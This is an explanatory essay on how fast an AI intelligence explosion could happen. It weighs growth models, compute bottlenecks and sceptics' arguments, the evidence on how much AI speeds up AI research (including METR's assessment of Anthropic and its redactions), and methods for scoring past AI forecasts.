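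The argument also relies on extrapolation. Research staff have grown 2.4-fold a year, or about five doublings since late 2022. A takeoff that multiplied research effort a thousandfold would require *r* to hold for another ten doublings, even though AI would be doing work that people did throughout the data. Chess and computer vision are also narrow fields and may not be representative of AI research as a whole.

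Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and write that they don't put much faith in its specific numbers. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on the forum LessWrong still worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence, since half of the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five employees of AI laboratories. Critics made the same complaint about Bio Anchors, and it is fair here too, although Davidson and Houlden state the caveat openly.

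### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli's own model separates the quality of AI researchers from their number. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much of that work it does per unit of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and run out of capacity.

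To measure capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's suite. By this measure, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that previously only people could do. The estimated return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. Any doubt about whether METR's tasks resemble real research also applies to this part of the model.

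Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the share depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more useful result is that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

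### Would experiments hold everything up?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might be waiting for experiments to finish. Tadepalli's model leaves out this limit because it covers only the computing power that runs the AI researchers.

Economists describe the problem with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Here is what happens to research output if labour and computing power start out equally important and only labour increases:

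| AI researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times the output | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an explosion driven by software alone is possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have set it off without AI.

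Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on leading AI companies, and got opposite answers from two versions of the analysis. Labour and computing power replace each other easily in one version, but hardly at all in the other, which allows for the growing size of the leading models. Model size matters because, if a company's computing power grows tenfold but the best models also take ten times as much computing power to train, the company can run no more full-scale experiments than before.

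Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If a trick that works on a small model usually works on a large one, total computing power is the better measure, and the bottleneck is mild. If many tricks fail at full scale, the number of full-scale experiments matters more. Data on company budgets don't show which is the case, and figures from the rest of the economy don't help much either. Models of AI-driven growth often set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, but according to Tadepalli these numbers are based on how capital replaces labour across whole economies, a very different setting from an AI laboratory.

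Believers in a fast takeoff can also answer that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training a model of a given quality takes half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. This helps less if researchers always need to test on the newest and largest models.

A bottleneck in computing power also wouldn't rule out every kind of intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots manufacture more of them. These would relieve the shortage, but more slowly, because building factories takes time.

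### Naam's case against a fast takeoff

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In Naam's view, even fully autonomous AI research would face diminishing returns.

The calculation uses a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) that breaks the loop into links. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, and the loop sustains itself if the product reaches 1. In the simple growth equation, the link from software to effort is 1 and the link from effort back to software is *r*, so the product is *r*. A longer loop can be weak even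 if no single link is very weak. For example, three links of 0.5 each multiply to 0.125, an eighth of what is needed.

Naam's most striking evidence is about the link between AI use and experiments. OpenAI increased *tokens* (the chunks of text that a language model processes) per researcher by a factor of 124, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. That is almost seven doublings of token use, each of which came with about 7% more experiments.

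The comparison is weaker evidence that AI is unhelpful than it seems, because researchers may have designed better experiments without running many more. They may also have lacked the chips to run more, which would suggest a compute bottleneck rather than unhelpful AI. And when tokens are cheap, people use them for less important tasks, which lowers the average value of a token even if those used for important work are as valuable as before.

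A follow-up published in October, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026), challenges the idea that using a very large number of agents could make up for this. Naam reads the experiments so far as showing that adding agents gets work done faster but does much less to solve harder problems, and that the gains may stop altogether. That corresponds to a low λ in the growth equation. If it holds for AI research, estimates of *r* based on human teams are too high. Naam admits that there is less experimental data than one would like.

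The economists whose model Naam used are less sure. In their own rough calculation, the loop is also too weak at present but appears to be getting stronger. Two of them wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They considered several reasons why one might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

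There seems to be a deeper problem with measuring the loop today. Published estimates of *r* are around 1, while a loop five to ten times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Much of the gap probably arises because *r* describes a world in which AI supplies all the research effort, and Naam's data come from one in which people still do a good part of it. When tasks depend on each other, automating the first half speeds up the whole only modestly, because people still have to do the rest. So someone who expects a fast takeoff should also predict a weak loop in 2026. Naam would answer that automation doesn't abolish diminishing returns. That is true, but nobody has established how steep they are.

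Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. This part of the case is much weaker since METR's November report on Anthropic, which estimated that the speed of progress had doubled, though Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report. But this doubling isn't a self-sustaining acceleration. AI assistance could double the pace once, and with an *r* of 0.8, progress would then gradually slow down again.

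Other sceptics reach a similar view for different reasons. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026) summarises an estimate by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, argues that the more agents and computing power a company applies to a problem, the more repetition and loss it gets. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI does every task that anyone can specify, because people will still do the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but have shipped only moderately faster.

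The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the opposite case in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He compares AI research to the part of mathematics at which AI improved abruptly, where success is easy to check and persistence helps. An AI company will accept a training trick even if nobody knows why it works, whereas a mathematician wants to understand why a theorem is true. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks somebody could have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, two years earlier by combining ideas that already existed. If progress mostly consists of such combinations, AI could find many of them quickly.

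One objection was that choosing a meaningful score is harder than improving it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that AI research already has good scores, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. The reply works for the stage of training in which models learn to predict text. It is less convincing for research judgment, where METR's graders still found models weak in November.

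### Observations that would tell the models apart

An obvious test is whether software keeps doubling faster. With β at 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, the third doubling would take about 9 months if *r* is 1.2 and 16 months if it is 0.8. Today's estimates of software progress disagree by far more than that, so the difference would be hard to detect. The test is also reliable only once AI does nearly all of the research. Before that, progress can speed up because AI is taking over more tasks, whatever *r* is.

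The compute bottleneck is easier to test early. A company could give randomly chosen teams ten times as much AI assistance but no additional chips, and compare the improvements they find with those of other teams. Based on the table above, the increase would be 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if it is 2. To find out whether small experiments are enough, the company could check how often a technique found on small models still works on its largest one. A chip shortage would provide a cruder test without an experiment. If computing power stopped growing for a year and software progress continued at the same pace, that would be evidence against the bottleneck.

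To test Naam's claim about parallel agents, researchers would have to use the same set of unsolved research problems throughout and vary only the number of agents. They would then check whether a thousand agents solve problems that ten can't, even with more time.

Narayanan and Tadepalli disagree about what happens as automation approaches 100%. Narayanan expects nothing dramatic. In Tadepalli's model, cutting the share of work that only people can do from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling on research output more than 350-fold, although a company would need far more efficient AI to get near it. If AI takes over most of the remaining tasks and projects still take about as long as before, the reason is probably the unspecified work between tasks that Narayanan describes.

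Ord's generation time is the easiest measure to track, because it only requires knowing how long a company takes to get from one model to a successor that contributes more to research. If that time stays at several months, capabilities may still rise quickly, but a takeoff cannot happen in days.

According to METR's note, the most uncertain link in the loop is how much a more capable AI raises the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues published a list of measurements that companies could feasibly share to reduce this uncertainty. Companies have released some useful figures in 2026, but outsiders can't make most of these measurements without their cooperation.

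## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Published estimates of how much AI speeds up the people who use it range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speedup. Some of this range reflects real progress, since the lowest estimate comes from early 2025 and the highest from October 2026. But the estimates also measure different things, such as how long a task takes or how fast a company's models improve, and some methods give much stronger evidence than others.

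| Evidence, strongest first | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Whether AI changed the time that particular tasks take | Other kinds of work, and newer models |
| Outside assessment using a company's internal data | How fast the company's models are improving | How much of the change AI caused |
| Company counts of code or completed tasks | How much work the company gives to AI | How much slower the work would go without AI |
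| Staff survey | What staff believe, and perhaps which way things are moving | The size of the effect |

This ranking is by strength of proof, and some of the higher-ranked evidence is less relevant to forecasts. METR's two experiments studied open-source programmers, while forecasters mostly want to know about research inside AI companies.

### Experiments with and without AI

METR ran the first experiment between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike on average, so a difference in working time should come from the AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them faster. This mismatch is a large part of why researchers distrust self-reported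 speedups.

In the follow-up, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, the original developers' tasks took 18% less time (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers' tasks took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change. The estimates correspond to speedups of about 1.2 (1 ÷ 0.82) for the original developers and 1.04 (1 ÷ 0.96) for the new ones.

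METR considers both numbers too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

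The measured speedup can depend heavily on which tasks developers submit. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI, and three that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 130 hours by hand and 69 with AI, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer submits only the first seven, METR measures a speedup of 70 ÷ 63, or 1.1.

Nobody knows how closely this example matches what happened. METR thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. It also thinks the missing developers probably included the heaviest users of AI. The effects of other faults are less obvious. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, and people who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than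 a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster.

METR has considered running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving every developer the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would prevent developers from holding back individual tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part.

Both results are now old, since the first trial tested the AI of early 2025 and the second mostly that of late 2025. If time horizons double every four months, they have grown more than twentyfold since the first trial ended. Citing the 19% slowdown as evidence about present models is a mistake, though the slowdown is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge their own speed.

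### What staff believe

Surveys are cheap and can cover AI companies, where outsiders can't run experiments. METR (2026), in a May note on its own survey of AI users, calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. It says their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR asked about speed and value separately because the two can differ a lot. For example, someone who uses AI to make a chart they would otherwise have skipped produces something extra but saves no time.

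In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated how much Claude Mythos Preview sped up their coding, and the geometric mean of their answers was a factor of 4. The AI Futures Project compares this with an earlier survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the median was 1.25. Subtracting one from each figure to get the added speed gives a rise from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, or 3.6 doublings. The forecasters grant that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that the estimated growth rate still holds unless employees exaggerated much more in the later survey.

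That holds if staff exaggerate the *gain* by a constant factor. If they instead overstate the whole uplift by 20%, the true values are 1.04 and 3.3, and the gain grew 56-fold rather than 12-fold. So even a constant bias could badly distort the trend. The surveys also reported different kinds of average and covered different groups, with the earlier one drawing on the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool.

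*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the average had reached about 12 by October in informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the most capable internal model made them. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) instead describes 12 as the top of the range. METR gave the polls little weight.

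Anthropic has also used a staff survey to argue that AI was not close to automating research. Its February 2026 risk report cited the survey to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

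### What companies count

Companies can also measure how much work AI does, for example the share of research it leads or the number of tasks it completes. Neither measure directly shows how much faster the research goes.

Suppose a company reports that AI led 25% of its research, under human supervision. If people would otherwise have done that share themselves, and handing it over took none of their time, they would have 75% of the work left to do. Research would then go 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast, which is a speedup of 33% rather than 25%. Time spent on supervision lowers that figure, and AI help with the work that people still lead raises it. If AI led some work that nobody would have done before, the 25% overstates how much human work AI replaced.

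A company can also report how many research tasks its AI agents complete without help. To convert that success rate into time saved, we need to know how much time people lose when an agent fails. Suppose each task takes a person three hours, explaining it to the agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and the person does the task themselves if the agent fails. At a 50% success rate, the person spends an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 hours per task, a speedup of 1.5. At 25%, the speedup is only 1.09, so doubling the success rate can make the gain more than five times as large. But if explaining and checking take an hour and a half, even a 50% success rate saves no time.

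Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. A rising success rate understates the agents' progress if researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if researchers are mainly learning which tasks suit an agent.

### From code to capability

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

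Coding is also only part of the job. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 20 on everything else, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes two hours, so the same work takes 22 hours, and the researcher is 40 ÷ 22, or 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the total. In general, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, then

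total speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

This formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but Anthropic's engineers evidently don't. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and coding used to take half the time, code output could at most double, but it rose eightfold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. For instance, if code and other work count equally and can partly replace each other, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

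Others at METR disagree with Kwa, whose claim depends heavily on its proviso. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Kwa's note described being able to test more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often, which would mean that much of the extra code is worth little.

Speeding up researchers also doesn't speed up the improvement of a company's models by the same factor, because testing new ideas takes chips and part of each model's improvement comes from using more computing power in training. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra calculates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of overall progress. If better algorithms used to supply half of all progress and the other half continues at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power for experiments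 matter equally, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times (3²) the labour.

The table runs the same assumptions forwards:

| Starting point | Researchers' labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding ten times as fast, and half the job | 1.8× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| A fourfold speedup of the whole job | 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| A ninefold speedup of the whole job | 9× | 3× | 2× |

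Cotra gives a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then settles on about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra notes that this fits well with the twelvefold speedup that staff reported. The fit is fairly weak support, because the result is very sensitive to the assumed speedup in overall progress. If AI were the whole cause and overall progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.1, the same steps would give a labour uplift of 1.4. A factor of 2.9 would give 23. METR's analysis of Anthropic's benchmarks produced values across that entire range.

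On these assumptions, the calculation shows that faster coding alone could not have doubled the pace of progress. Either AI now helps with nearly everything researchers do, or something else caused much of the acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about overall progress comes from the assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff and examined data on training, computing power, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the report, which Salvaggio had described as commissioned, but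 it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

Most of the team supported the conclusion that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to broader work, and Kinniment and colleagues reported later that month that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by when most of Anthropic's employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. It estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025. The estimate's 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Alternative assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

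When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because the analysis understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow period before October 2025 would also make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

Outsiders can at least examine the points on the published graph. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw the graph without trend lines, with public models only, and with only the largest models. dprkay thinks the data fit a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR argues against a jump with no lasting acceleration, and the newer unreleased models support that argument. But a jump combined with a smaller acceleration would imply something rather different for 2027 than a doubled pace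 would.

The cause is much harder to establish than the acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, so its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration applies only to October 2026. METR says it had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet entirely on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw early signs of this.

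The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a good rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began improving about twice as fast. nostalgebraist asks why this isn't the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

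METR's view that AI became the main cause only later is compatible with such a start. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If reinforcement learning explains the change, Anthropic's progress should settle at the new pace even as its AI gets better at research. If AI assistance explains it, OpenAI, whose researchers also use agents heavily, should show a second acceleration. According to nostalgebraist, each company has had only one acceleration so far. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning, which are the obvious evidence for deciding between the explanations, but METR's reasons for the 80% aren't public.

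Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that even someone who doubts AI's role has to accept that, if research labour didn't grow much, the same effort now produces more progress than before. That would also strengthen the feedback loop behind a rapid takeoff. Davidson also argues that the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a chip shortage would hold research back, though a shortage could still do so later.

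### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR writes in the report's summary that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. So readers learn that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but they can't see the analysis behind that finding.

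By the academic standard, the central claim is unsupported, because outsiders can't repeat the analysis, try another model of the data or look for errors like those titotal found in the *AI 2027* code. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second analyst might reach a different answer. METR thinks readers have to rely on its judgment more than they ideally would.

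Anthropic said that the redacted details could help other developers speed up. In a post that Brinsa credits to Associated Press reporting, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason. The agency's story also ran as ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This defense is hard to dismiss, since a technique that doubled a company's progress would be very valuable to a rival, and anyone worried about rapid takeoff has a reason not to want it published. But a company would also give this reason if it only wanted to hide embarrassing evidence.

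When evidence isn't published, readers can rely on an assessor who has seen it and whom they have reason to trust, as investors rely on auditors. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% belief that the pace of progress has doubled, and thinks METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. A report of a doubling should raise that belief to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. If the reader thinks a company could mislead METR by choosing what to show it, and so raises the 20% to 40%, the result is 46%. Two reasonable readers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same report because they disagree about how easily METR could be misled.

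METR's record supports the more trusting figure. METR published the 2025 trial in which AI slowed developers down, and it told Anthropic that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report was inadequate. It had seen private material for that review too, including results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for faster research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed.

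There are also reasons for caution. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR needs companies' goodwill for future access, and it admits that criticising redactions could put that at risk. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

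Firms have incentives both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up their research, so readers can't simply adjust for bias in one direction. A company that sells shares benefits from the impression that its research is speeding up. But Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which Cotra summarises as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. That gives the company a reason to report progress below twice that rate.

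In August, Anthropic stated in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

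The one discrepancy that outsiders can document was therefore a small understatement. It is not enough to show a general bias, but it undermines the assumption that companies always exaggerate how fast they are moving. It became known only because someone outside the company had read both versions.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists most of these limits and still considers the central finding significant. That seems right for the claim that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks has sped up, which outsiders can partly check. The claim that AI caused 80% of the speedup deserves much less weight, and a forecaster who uses that figure should also show the result with 40%. If the acceleration is 1.9, using 40% lowers AI's contribution from a factor of 1.7 to about 1.4.

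Some checks would not require publishing trade secrets. A second team could partly replicate METR's work by analysing the same private data without seeing its conclusions. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, so that people who don't depend on its permission can read the full evidence. METR has also seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. If it sealed a copy now and opened it after the model's release, outsiders could check the forecasts' accuracy when the details would no longer help a competitor.

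## Scoring forecasts against what happened

A sealed forecast is useful only once someone opens and grades it. Many AI forecasts can now be graded, because their dates have passed or events have already settled them. Most are probabilities, so a single outcome can't prove a 20% forecast right or wrong, but it can show which of two forecasters deserves more trust.

### Scoring a probability

The *Brier score* is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a forecast that was certain and right, and negative for all others, so higher is better. These are the scores of two forecasters, with logarithms to base 2:

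| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Log score, if it happens | Log score, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −2.32 | −0.32 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | −6.64 | −0.01 |

Forecasters get their best expected score under both the Brier and logarithmic rules by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.16 from saying 20%, and a worse score of about 0.20 from saying 1% or 40%. The rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty that later forecasts can't offset.

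Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 1%. If the event happens, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 20 to 1, and their logarithmic scores differ by log₂ 20, or 4.32. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the second by only 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or 1.24 to 1. It would take about 14 such non-events to offset one event that happened.

### Ten questions and one trend

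Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten events a 20% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and all ten happen. If the events are independent, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 20¹⁰ to 1, or about ten trillion to one. But if the events are record scores on ten AI benchmarks, one new training method may have raised all ten. If so, the forecasters disagreed only about whether such a method would arrive, and the evidence favours the first by only about 20 to 1.

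On most sets of questions, a forecaster's scores are partly correlated. If the scores on any two of *n* questions have a correlation of ρ, the average of all *n* scores is as informative as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent scores. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are as informative as just under two. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind therefore helps very little, and much less than adding questions about something else, such as revenue or employment.

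### Testing a distant forecast early

Readers can learn something about a forecast for 2035 well before then if the reasoning behind it also has implications for next year. For example, a reader might put the odds of a fast takeoff at 1 to 4, or 20%. If people who expect a fast takeoff give a certain test result next year a 60% chance, and people who don't give it 20%, then seeing that result should triple the reader's odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Not seeing it should halve them to 1 to 8, or 11%. If both groups had given the result a 60% chance, it would not have changed the odds.

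METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute used this idea in a pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked the participants, for example, how likely AI progress is to become more than three times as fast if AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Answers like these show in advance which test results should change a person's mind about takeoff, and by how much.

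In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even the most sceptical academic computer scientists would have agreed that certain signs should cause alarm, such as AI solving the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems. Aaronson now complains that each time AI passes such a test, some people name a harder one and deny ever having doubted that AI would pass the last.

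People can have a good reason to drop an old test, as they did when they learned that a computer could master chess without being able to do much else. But a sceptic who makes that argument only after a computer has passed the test can't expect much credit for it.

### AI researchers and the mathematics of 2026

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers again in December 2024. More than 1,000 people who had published at top conferences took part, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054.

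AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture among the old problems that people resolved this year with substantial help from AI. Some smaller results needed no laboratory. A 16-year-old student solved combinatorial conjectures by running a set of AI tools from a laptop, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

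The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late. The median alone doesn't determine what probability they had given to 2026. If the chance is the same every year, a median 30 years away means 2.3% a year, or about 4% by September 2026. Somebody who had said 50% would have given the outcome about 12 times as much probability. This is strong evidence against the researchers' view of mathematics, but events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen.

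Other forecasters also expected a longer wait. Their questions set different conditions:

| Who answered | Forecast | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Median of about 2054 | AI solves a problem like a Millennium problem |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 60% by 2040 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists |
| Metaculus forecasters | Median of December 2035 | AI solves one independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it |

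A proof by a mathematician working with Claude clearly meets LEAP's condition and can make that forecast look far too cautious. The same proof could leave the Metaculus (2024) question, which had only 17 forecasters, unresolved for years, because journals are slow and someone has to decide what counts as independent.

LEAP's experts also disagreed much more than you would guess from the 60%. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and is generally bullish about AI, gave only a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

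Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses after OpenAI announced solutions to more than a hundred problems on 6 October. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". The collection isn't a survey, since people who were stunned are more likely to write in than people who weren't, but it shows that the surprise extended to specialists in the problems.

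### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had 169 participants and 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 that have resolved. Four concerned AI: scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI reached in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

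| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But better language models caused all four surprises, so a fairer figure is perhaps 3 or 4 to 1. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more.

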